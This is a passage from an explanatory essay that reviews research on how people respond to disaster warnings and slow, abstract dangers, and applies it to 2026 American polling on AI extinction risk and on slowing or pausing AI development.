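- had seen storm conditions for themselves,
- had seen other people responding, for example by leaving, or
- expected the storm to affect them severely.

Demographic characteristics had weaker effects, although *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* notes that they may work indirectly. Income, for instance, might affect evacuation by determining who lives in a mobile home. Where people live and what they have heard and seen therefore seem to be better predictors of evacuation than demographic characteristics such as age. That is encouraging for officials, who can change what people hear.

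Surveys after a disaster can't easily show whether people left because they saw their neighbours leave. Neighbours live in the same flood zone and hear the same orders. If an order empties a street, every household that left will also have seen its neighbours leave, even if nobody copied anybody. The link between seeing neighbours leave and leaving is consistent enough that some imitation is likely, but how much is unclear.

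Memory is another difficulty, because people who fled may later remember being more frightened than they were. The psychologist Roxane Cohen Silver and her colleagues reduced this problem by surveying more than 1,600 Floridians in the 60 hours before Hurricane Irma reached the state and again several weeks afterwards. In their initial analyses, people's own sense of risk was the strongest predictor of evacuation. But some people's sense of risk did not match the zones that emergency agencies had marked as most dangerous, so people can act sensibly on a mistaken belief about the danger where they live.

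### What should a warning contain?

Disaster researchers generally advise officials to make warnings specific and consistent, repeat them through several sources, and say what people should do. Much of the evidence comes from warnings that went badly, so it is more useful for showing what goes wrong when a warning lacks one of these features than for measuring how much the feature helps.

A warning that specifies the place, the time and the likely harm lets people answer the questions in Lindell and Perry's model without investigating. After the first eruptions of Mount St Helens, many residents knew where the danger was but not when it would strike, and they listened to the radio four or more times a day. The hurricane research also supports being specific about harm, because people who expect to be severely affected are more likely to leave.

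Conflicting messages send people back to milling, as the announcements in the South Tower did. Many survivors from that tower said the announcements made it harder to get out, mainly by telling people to return to their offices. Officials may be right to change their advice as they learn more, but they need to explain the change so that people don't have to guess which message to follow.

The main argument for repeating warnings is that people miss messages and, when they do hear one, usually look for confirmation from a different source and through a different channel. But repeating a message through the same channel may accomplish nothing. Staff in the lobby of the North Tower repeatedly tried to order an evacuation over the public address system, but the crash had damaged the equipment and nobody upstairs heard them. In Saragosa, repeating the warning on the English station would not have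 helped the Spanish-speaking listeners.

Finally, people need to know what to do. Among World Trade Center survivors, 24 per cent in the North Tower and 29 per cent in the South Tower said a lack of clear instructions had hindered them. Even a warning that names an action can leave a lot out. Notices about contaminated water often tell people to boil what they drink but don't mention ice, brushing teeth or washing vegetables. The surveys on floods and imaginary hurricanes suggest that a warning should also explain why the action would work.

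### Do false alarms stop people from listening?

In the fable, a boy cries wolf so often that nobody comes when a wolf appears. Tornado warnings in the United States provide a good test, because forecasters publish their errors. They measure the false-alarm ratio:

false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct warnings).

The national figure is about 75 per cent, so a tornado follows roughly one warning in four.

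It may be sensible to respond to a warning even when most warnings are false alarms. Suppose a family would go down to the basement for half an hour if the chance of a tornado in the warned area were above 5 per cent. If 75 per cent of warnings are false alarms, the chance is 25 per cent, and if 90 per cent are, it is still 10 per cent, so the family should take shelter in both cases. Evacuating for a hurricane can mean missing days of work and paying for a hotel. If the family would leave home only when the chance of a damaging storm was above 20 per cent, the same increase in false alarms would lead them to stay. False alarms should therefore matter most when responding is a heavy burden.

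Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. But they compared areas and did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning.

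In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) came closer to measuring behaviour by asking people, within a month of a tornado warning, what they had done. People were less likely to have taken protective action in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. But that share did not predict how common they thought false alarms were. People might pick up a local habit of ignoring warnings without keeping count of false alarms, or the counties might differ in some unmeasured way.

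Other researchers have found little or no effect of false alarms on whether people respond to warnings. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual false-alarm ratio in a respondent's county did not predict whether they took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take it. But the average ratio in these counties was close to 88 per cent, and about 30 per cent of respondents lived where every warning in the previous five years had been false. With false alarms so common almost everywhere, an effect would have been hard to detect. Trainor and colleagues note that most earlier work, including research on hurricanes and floods, found no drop in response after false alarms.

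Stories about individual disasters don't establish whether false alarms cost lives. The weather presenter James Spann is sure they did in Alabama in 2011, when almost 80 per cent of the warnings in Birmingham were false, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. But that rate was barely above the national average, so it can't by itself explain an exceptional death toll.

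False alarms probably do some harm, but there is little evidence for the popular belief that a few of them will make everyone stop listening. The strongest evidence of harm comes from casualty figures, which don't show why people died. Much of the evidence against harm comes from people's accounts of their own behaviour.

Forecasters can't simply issue fewer warnings, either, because requiring stronger evidence means missing more tornadoes. Ripberger and colleagues found in 2015 that missed tornadoes, like false alarms, lowered trust in the National Weather Service. Since 2012 the service has reduced its false-alarm ratio, but it has also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given people less notice. Simmons and Sutter calculated that false alarms and the length of notice affect casualties by about the same amount, so the harm from shorter notice could cancel out the benefit of fewer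 false alarms.

### What a warning about a new technology lacks

Most people who hear a hurricane warning have seen what a hurricane does, if only on television. Recent experience, their own or a neighbour's, makes them expect more harm from the next one. Nobody has lived through the loss of control that some AI researchers fear, so people have no such memory to draw on when they hear a warning, and no record of past cases by which to judge a forecaster. A tornado warning expires within hours, and anyone can then see whether it was right. An AI warning with no date can't be proved wrong in the same way, which makes it hard to judge the charge that such warnings are repeated false alarms.

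A coastal family can reach safety from a hurricane within a day by driving inland, but a household cannot make itself safe from AI that quickly. Hurricane warnings in the United States come from a public weather service that sells nothing and has issued thousands of forecasts. Warnings about AI come from companies, campaigners and scientists, none of whom has a comparable record and some of whom contradict one another. In a disaster, such contradictions would lead people to look for more information.

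Earthquakes are a closer comparison to AI risk than hurricanes are. Seismologists might say only that a region has a 67 per cent chance of a damaging earthquake within 30 years. Lindell and Perry write that without a deadline, people tend to put off preparing and just follow the news, often until the earthquake happens. But people in earthquake zones can still strap the water heater to the wall this weekend, and they know from other cities what an earthquake does to a house.

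## Why do abstract and slow-moving dangers move people less?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tried to explain why some dangers alarm people and others don't, mostly by studying technologies such as nuclear power and, later, by studying climate change. Some of their intuitive explanations have done poorly in later tests.

### Dread and the unknown

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues noticed that the public and technical experts disagreed about which technologies were risky. In research published from 1978 onward, they asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and how new it is. This method, called the psychometric approach, measures perceived risk with rating scales rather than accident statistics.

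Many of the ratings were correlated. For example, people typically judged voluntary risks to be well known and controllable too. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated ratings with a few underlying scores, and found that two scores could summarize the ratings. "Dread" is high for dangers that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, such as a nuclear reactor accident. "Unknown risk" is high for dangers that are new, poorly understood or hard to detect, such as radiation. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) maps 81 hazards by these two scores. Experts seemed to judge risk differently, since their estimates were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics.

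Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, used the map of risk perceptions to explain why global warming did not frighten Americans. If people think of it as a gradual change in the weather, it seems familiar and fairly controllable, because they could, for example, move from Miami to Vancouver if Miami got too hot. Only sudden, catastrophic change is likely to cause dread.

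AI is harder to place because the word covers very different systems. A system that nobody can correct or switch off would score high on both dread and unknown risk, close to a reactor accident. A chatbot that helps with homework is familiar, and people choose to use it. Someone who rates "AI" on a single scale may have either in mind.

Recent psychometric research on AI focuses on how people weigh risks against benefits. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) measures this in the general public, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the public with academic AI experts, and *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compares Germany with China. These studies are therefore better evidence of whether people accept AI than of whether they dread it.

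In earlier studies of other technologies, people who thought a technology was useful also tended to think it was safe. Inferring safety from usefulness is questionable, because people usually keep using a dangerous technology only if it is useful. The inference is especially questionable for AI, since the usefulness of today's chatbots is little evidence about the safety of a much more capable system.

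The psychometric map also has limits in explaining behaviour. It uses average ratings, so a hazard that half the respondents rate 1 and the other half 7 looks the same as one that everybody rates 4. Researchers also draw people's attention to hazards by asking about them, so a person might give AI a high score for dread and then not think about it again for a month.

### Feelings, and what people learn from experience

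In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argued that the emotions people feel while deciding affect what they do, and that these emotions often differ from their considered view of the risk. Someone with a phobia of lifts may know that the lift is safe and still take the stairs. Weber suggested that the opposite happens with global warming, where people accept that the danger is serious but feel no alarm. A danger's name can also matter, as reports of "mad cow disease" frighten people more than reports that use the scientific terms.

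Weber thinks personal experience alarms people more than statistics do. To show that the two can lead to different choices, she described experiments in which people chose between two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, 90 per cent of the cards paid $10 and the rest paid nothing, so the average was also $9. Some people learned what was in the decks by turning over as many cards as they liked, and 24 per cent of them chose the certain $9. Others saw pie charts of the decks, and 72 per cent of them chose it.

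One reason is that people who sample may never meet the rare outcome. Someone who turns over ten cards has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of not seeing a single losing one. Another is that people give more weight to recent experience. A simple way to write this is

new impression = old impression + w × (latest outcome − old impression),

where w is the weight of the latest outcome. Suppose a river floods a town in 5 per cent of years, w is 0.2, and a newcomer begins with no sense of danger at all. After her first flood, she feels as if the yearly chance were 20 per cent, four times the true figure. Each dry year then takes away a fifth of that impression. After seven dry years it is below 5 per cent, and after ten it is about 2 per cent. She is too worried just after a flood and not worried enough most of the time.

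Most people's experience of AI is of everyday tasks such as drafting a letter, where the chatbot may make a mistake but nothing terrible happens. Researchers who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour have had different experiences, much as climate scientists had seen changes in the Arctic that few Americans had seen.

But the theory doesn't clearly predict that people will be calm about a danger they have only read about. In Weber's own example of vaccination, a statistic causes more alarm than experience does. Parents who read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a common vaccine may refuse it, while doctors who remember thousands of uneventful injections recommend it. By the same reasoning, someone who reads that AI has a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity should be terrified. Weber noted that people sometimes ignore a small risk, as when they fail to buy subsidised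 flood insurance, and suggested that whether they ignore it or become alarmed might depend on how dreaded and how unknown it is. That was only a hypothesis, and without it the theory can explain alarm and indifference equally well.

Alarm may not lead to much action either. Weber used the term "single action bias" for the tendency to do one thing about a danger and then stop, presumably because doing something relieves the worry. American farmers who were concerned about global warming in the early 1990s tended to change how they farmed, change how they priced their crops or lobby the government, but rarely did more than one of these. People worried about AI might likewise sign a petition and feel that they have dealt with the matter. Another possible explanation for the farmers' behavior is that those who had already protected themselves in one way had less need of a second.

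### Does a distant danger feel less real?

Psychological distance is how remote something feels in time, space, social closeness or likelihood. According to Trope and Liberman's construal level theory (2003), people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. For example, someone might think of next summer's holiday as "a rest", but the day before it starts, they think about packing and catching the train. Weber applied this to climate change. Coastal flooding in 50 years is abstract and evokes little feeling, whereas the sacrifice of using less petrol is immediate and easy to imagine.

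People also value distant benefits less, and not at a steady rate. Economists often describe this with a hyperbolic formula,

present value = benefit ÷ (1 + k × delay),

where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and the delay is in years, putting off a benefit from today to next year halves its value, while putting it off from year five to year six reduces it by only 14 per cent. Measures against a slow danger look unattractive because the sacrifice comes now and the benefit comes later. Weber pointed out that the formula mostly restates the impatience it is supposed to explain. She and her colleagues found a possible cause in the order in which people think of reasons. People normally begin with the reasons for having something now, and these get in the way of the reasons for waiting. When the researchers asked for the reasons for waiting first, people became much more patient.

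Psychological distance became a standard explanation for inaction on climate change, and campaigners tried to make the problem feel closer. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) cites the familiar pictures of Arctic animals as an example of what campaigners wanted to avoid, since most people will never encounter one of these animals.

van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the evidence in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and found little support for the idea. In opinion polls, most people said climate change was already happening and was happening near them. Those who saw it as more distant did not necessarily do less about it, and messages that made it seem closer did not reliably lead people to do more. Such messages may not even change how distant the problem feels: *Whose house is on fire; when will we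 fail?* reports inconsistent effects from stressing that climate change is near in time or affects people like oneself.

Weber may still have been right about distance in 2006 despite the polls, because by 2023 people had heard about climate change for decades and many had lived through unusual heat. The weak link between feeling that climate change is close and acting on it is a bigger problem for the theory. If distance were the main obstacle, those people should be doing noticeably more. Convincing people that the danger from AI is near might therefore change what they believe without changing what they do.

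### Can people run out of worry?

Weber also described a "finite pool of worry", the idea that people can worry only so much, so concern about one danger displaces concern about another. In one experiment, Argentine farmers rated how much they worried about politics, the weather, the prices of their supplies and the price of their crops. When they considered the same farming decisions again with a forecast of bad weather, they rated their worry about the weather higher and their worry about politics lower, although nothing political had changed. This may reflect a limit on worry, or it may result from rating several worries side by side, since a farmer might lower one score just to show that another now mattered more.

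The COVID-19 pandemic provided a larger test. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. If people had only a fixed amount of worry, their concern about climate change should have dropped sharply. The average answer did not change significantly on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents had become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real, and 55 per cent called it a bigger threat to the world than COVID-19, while 33 per cent said the reverse.

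Attention did fall. Evensen and colleagues also counted words in about 124 million British tweets. The share that contained "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 per cent in the year before March 2020 to 0.064 per cent in the months after. People can evidently talk less about a danger without changing their minds about how serious it is. This matters for politics because legislators may notice what people are talking about more than what they would tell a pollster.

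The survey is not decisive, however. It measured people's beliefs about climate change rather than their anxiety, which is closer to what the theory is about. A third of the original respondents did not take part the second time. School strikes and wildfires between the two rounds might also have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. Other researchers have found signs that climate worry did fall during the pandemic, and the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

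### Does talk of extinction draw concern away from present harms?

Critics make a similar argument about AI when they say that doomsday talk distracts people from present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The experiments ran in the first half of 2024, with 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3.

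Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing.

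| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

\* Statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

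Reading about extinction made people take extinction somewhat more seriously. The results give little support to the idea that it also distracted them from present harms, which would have made the figures in the lower three rows negative. Only one is negative, a drop of 0.42 in Study 2 that narrowly missed significance after correction and did not reappear in the larger Study 3. However, participants read just five headlines once, so these results can't show what years of news coverage might do.

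Hoes and Gilardi also concluded that people are much more concerned about immediate than existential risks. Their participants rated immediate harms as more likely but about equal in impact. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the experiments, objects that this shows only that people think extinction is less likely, which is unsurprising because the other harms are already happening. One reader replied that talk of present harms might still draw concern away from extinction, a separate question that the distraction tests don't answer.

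The experiments also cover only individual opinion, while critics worry about institutions too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't settle whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise or regulators' attention. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, has said he was wrong about both individual opinion and institutions. He thinks campaigners on present harms and on catastrophic risk have often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

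### How bad do people think extinction would be?

It is odd that Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated the impact of existential harm about the same as that of bias or job losses. Perhaps they found extinction too abstract to rate, or perhaps they just used the top of the scale for everything bad. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) looked at the question more closely in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes:

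- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe kills 80 per cent of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe kills everyone.

Most participants ranked A best and C worst. A person who thinks mainly about the victims will call the difference between A and B greater than the difference between B and C, because it involves four times as many deaths. Parfit thought the second difference was greater, because humanity can recover from B but not from C. Schubert and colleagues describe people who agree with him as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

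The question was answered by 1,251 Britons, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. Some saw the outcomes described above, and others saw an altered version. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked A best and C worst.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
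| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

People were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad when they had fewer deaths to think about, although the effect of the sterility scenario was not quite significant among Americans. A short reminder about the future roughly doubled the share of people who held this view in both countries. Many people apparently hadn't considered what extinction would prevent, and gave it weight once they did. Asking people to assume a happy future made the largest difference, but that assumption is optimistic, and readers who expect a grim future have no reason to share it.

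By contrast, among 28 supporters of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) who considered existential risk the most important cause and gave the usual ranking, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version. An AI researcher who says "this could end humanity" may therefore mean something much worse than most listeners understand. But people don't need to share that view to want protection from AI, since a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity is reason enough.

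Most people think extinction is likely enough to deserve some attention. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and the median Chinese respondent at 15 per cent. The median respondents said the chance would have to be 30 and 40 per cent, respectively, for prevention to become society's very highest priority. In a separate survey, Americans ranked extinction prevention sixth of eight issues on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

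Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower that threshold. Before asking about human extinction, they asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. These participants then set a median threshold of 9.5 per cent for extinction, instead of 20. But when they had to divide resources between extinction and ordinary problems such as healthcare, they gave extinction no more priority than the control group did. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value, the method of multiplying each outcome's probability by its value, also failed to change people's priorities.

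The researchers' own results give some reason to doubt their suggestion that these priorities may be relatively fixed. The control group in the first experiment leaned slightly towards preventing extinction, while the one in the second, on the same scale, leaned towards the ordinary problems. In another of the surveys, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the "very highest priority" when the question mentioned no alternatives. People may not have settled priorities about extinction, which would make their answers depend heavily on the question.

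### Is AI still an abstract or a slow danger?

Climate change unfolds over decades, while AI systems can improve a great deal within a year. But rapid growth can look slow at first. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, list exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling, as one reason why warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public. If a capability doubles every four months, it grows from 1 to 2 in the first four months. Someone who expects the same increase every four months will predict a level of 10 after three years, but the true level will be 2⁹, or 512.

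Researchers seem to have rarely asked the public directly how soon it expects AI to become dangerous. Hoes and Gilardi came close by asking about the next ten years, and their participants thought existential harm less likely in that time than immediate harm. Surveys about extinction from any cause are a poorer guide. In two older ones, which Schubert and colleagues cite, most of those who expected humanity to die out thought it would take at least 500 years. This is compatible with the 5 per cent chance of extinction this century that Coleman's respondents gave, because a person can think extinction will probably take a thousand years and still see a small chance of it much sooner.

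By 2026, incidents involving AI systems were in the news, which should make the danger less abstract. Weber expected people to learn about global warming best by living through its effects, but most people only read about AI incidents, so they still learn from description. A cyberattack involving AI is also much more vivid evidence about hacking than about extinction, and a reader needs several further steps of argument to connect the two.

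Evidence from climate change suggests that news may have less effect than campaigners hope. Evensen and colleagues asked British respondents whether they had heard about six recent subjects, including the Australian wildfires, floods in the United Kingdom and the school strikes. For none of the six was having heard about it significantly related to a change in how serious people thought climate change was. The pandemic could have hidden an effect, and many respondents had probably formed firm opinions years before. Opinions about AI are newer and may be easier to change.

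Some harms from AI are already concrete, and people can experience them without following the news. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public concern rises when campaigners talk about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health instead of extinction. They have a professional interest in finding messages that work, but their advice fits Weber's view that experience alarms people more than statistics do. The advice is risky for anyone who wants a pause, because a person who fears for her job may want retraining or limits on automation, and she could get both while companies keep building more capable systems.

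## What does the public think about AI risk and about slowing AI down?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and most are concerned that it could threaten humanity. Whether most also say they want to halt its development depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question.

### The polls of autumn 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including majorities of both parties. About a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8 per cent thought it was too slow.

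Other polls have found similar results. In May, 71 per cent of respondents told The Economist and YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Fox News asked registered voters about the "use" of AI rather than its development, and six in ten thought it was moving too quickly (*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*).

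Polls that ask Americans about remedies find more support for slowing AI development than for stopping it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave Americans four options for what AI companies should do. Thirty per cent said companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 per cent said they should slow down. The other 23 per cent chose one of the two remaining options or gave no answer. CBS News, in *Will AI harm humans?*, similarly concluded from a poll of 2,051 adults on 16 to 18 September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

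Support for regulation is broader. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, found that 68 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22 per cent about the right amount and 8 per cent too much. When ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults a similar question from 9 to 13 October, two-thirds thought the federal government was doing too little and 22 per cent about the right amount, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The two results are close, and both surveys used panels recruited to represent the whole population rather than volunteers.

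Nearly all of these figures are American. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), Dreksler, Law and colleagues reviewed research mainly from North America and Europe. They noted that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain, and they warned against applying findings from one region to another. Poorer countries hardly appear in the research.

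### How many people fear extinction?

Three polls within a month produced very different figures. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Politico's poll of 2,064 adults on 13 to 15 September asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent called it "almost certain", 20 per cent significant and 26 per cent moderate, a total of 63 per cent. In the ABC poll, 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction.

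The polls' results are closer when only the strongest answers are counted. Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned, 37 per cent thought the risk significant or almost certain, and 33 per cent thought it high. So roughly a third of Americans seem to be seriously alarmed. The headline figures of 63 and 73 per cent also include people who are only mildly worried.

It is hard to know whether people who call a risk "moderate" mean a 5 per cent chance or a 30 per cent chance, and whether they are thinking of the next decade or the next thousand years.

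How likely people think extinction from AI is depends a good deal on the period they are asked about. The research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and estimated that 9 per cent of the population thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 per cent within 50 years. YouGov had recently asked a similar question without a time limit, and 44 per cent thought extinction very or somewhat likely. The two pollsters offered different answer options, which may also have contributed to the gap.

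People see other dangers from AI as greater. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 per cent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54 per cent that it would increase inequality. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 per cent were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own.

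A person who wants AI to slow down may therefore have quite different concerns from the signers of the extinction statement. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was driverless trucks taking his job, and then brought up the killer robots in *Terminator*. A pollster asking about the pace of AI would record both concerns as a single answer.

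### Slow down, pause, stop or ban?

The clearest evidence on wording comes from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which has an interest in the result. It advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, as TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* puts it. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was what AIPI called a ban on systems more powerful than today's, though it is really a pause because it would last only until research proves them safe.

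The table compares the results with those of the two September polls that also offered a halt of some kind.

| Poll | What people chose between | Chose the halt | Chose the main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | The ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Politico, September | A pause because AI is "good enough", or continued development for its benefits | 48% | 31% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Stopping until safety can be evaluated, slowing down, or two other options | 30% | 47% (slowing down) |
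| AI Policy Institute, June | The ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

Support for a halt ranges from 21 to 63 per cent, and both extremes come from one poll about the same ban. Support was 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation and 21 per cent when it was standards. That gap is far larger than the margins of error, which are usually between 2 and 4 points. If everyone who preferred the ban to standards also preferred it to no regulation, two-thirds of the ban's supporters (42 of 63 points) dropped it when the alternative was standards. AIPI concluded that voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than they were calling for prohibition. That seems right, but it means that supporters and opponents of a pause can each quote a true figure from this poll.

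The 48 per cent who chose a pause in Politico's poll probably include many people who would have preferred a slowdown. The poll didn't offer that option, so they had to choose the extreme they disliked less. Even if all of the 30 per cent who chose to stop in the Quinnipiac University Poll would also choose Politico's pause, about four in ten of those who wanted to slow down would have to join them to reach 48 per cent.

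AIPI found the same pattern when it asked about local data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Voters preferred banning them to allowing them with no AI-specific rules by 57 per cent to 21. When the alternative was data centres with safety rules and job protections, support for the ban fell to 38 per cent, and 47 per cent preferred the alternative.

AIPI's sampling and question wording are both reasons to be careful with its figures. Its respondents came from online panels that people sign up for, and a standard margin of error assumes a random sample. AIPI reports that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers, which eases the concern about the panel but doesn't test the wording. The description of mandatory standards included preventing AI from being used to make bioweapons, while the description of no regulation put all responsibility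 for illegal activity on users. Respondents preferred standards by 78 per cent to 8. A description that mentioned the cost to small companies might have narrowed the gap. But the Annenberg and ABC polls also found large majorities for more regulation, so the evidence of majority support doesn't depend on AIPI.

An older comparison suggests that small changes of wording may not matter much. After the pause letter of March 2023, YouGov tried three versions of a question about pausing some AI development, and found 58 to 61 per cent in support and 19 to 23 per cent opposed. Rethink Priorities tried to make the question more neutral. It said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where one YouGov version had mentioned more than 1,000 signers, and it briefly explained why others disagreed. Of its respondents, 51 per cent supported the pause, 25 per cent opposed it, 20 per cent were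 neutral and 4 per cent didn't know.

Support hardly varied among the three versions of YouGov's question, even though only one said how many eminent people had signed, a social cue that might be expected to raise support. Another version included a statement of opposition and still got 60 per cent. Rethink Priorities' lower figure may be due as much to its different sample as to its wording.

### Agreeing with whatever the pollster reads out

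AIPI got its highest figures by asking people whether they agreed with a statement. Eighty-six per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Eighty-four per cent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. Eighty-two per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. When AIPI asked about federal oversight in other ways, support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent.

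Part of the difference may be due to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. People may agree out of politeness, or because it takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Suppose 20 per cent of respondents agree with anything, and 70 per cent of the rest sincerely favour a rule on AI. The pollster will find that the share who agree with the rule is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%.

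If she reads the opposite statement to a similar group of people, the share who agree will be

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%.

The two shares add up to 120 per cent, and the 20-point surplus is the share of people who agree with anything. All three of AIPI's statements favoured control, so this check isn't possible for them.

The statements were also easy to agree with for other reasons. AIPI acknowledges that its question on the off switch did not specify a mechanism, and few people would want a powerful machine that nobody can turn off. The statement about Congress combines two claims, so someone who thinks the risk is serious but doesn't trust Congress to handle it has no good answer. Acquiescence can't fully explain the agreement, because AIPI also asked whether people supported or opposed single proposals, such as safety testing before release, without offering an alternative. Support was between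 59 and 71 per cent, no higher than in the forced choices.

Eighty-two per cent would forbid AI smarter than humans until companies can control it, while only 21 per cent preferred a halt at today's level to mandatory standards. These results are compatible, because a person can want standards for current systems and a halt later, before anyone builds superintelligence. That position is closer to the superintelligence statement of October 2025 than to the pause letter of 2023.

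### Does it matter if the question mentions China or the cost?

In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters whether they preferred a careful approach to AI, to manage potential risks to the United States, or rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In a similar AIPI poll from June 2024, 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI, according to TIME.

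These results show that mentioning China doesn't automatically produce a majority for speed. They don't measure how many people change their minds when China is mentioned, because the other option was always to be careful, which hardly anyone opposes. The 2025 Axios Harris poll had the same weakness. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that 77 per cent of respondents wanted companies to get AI right even if progress is slower, rather than advance rapidly despite errors. A better poll would ask half the sample whether the United States should slow down, and the other half whether it should slow down even if China does not.

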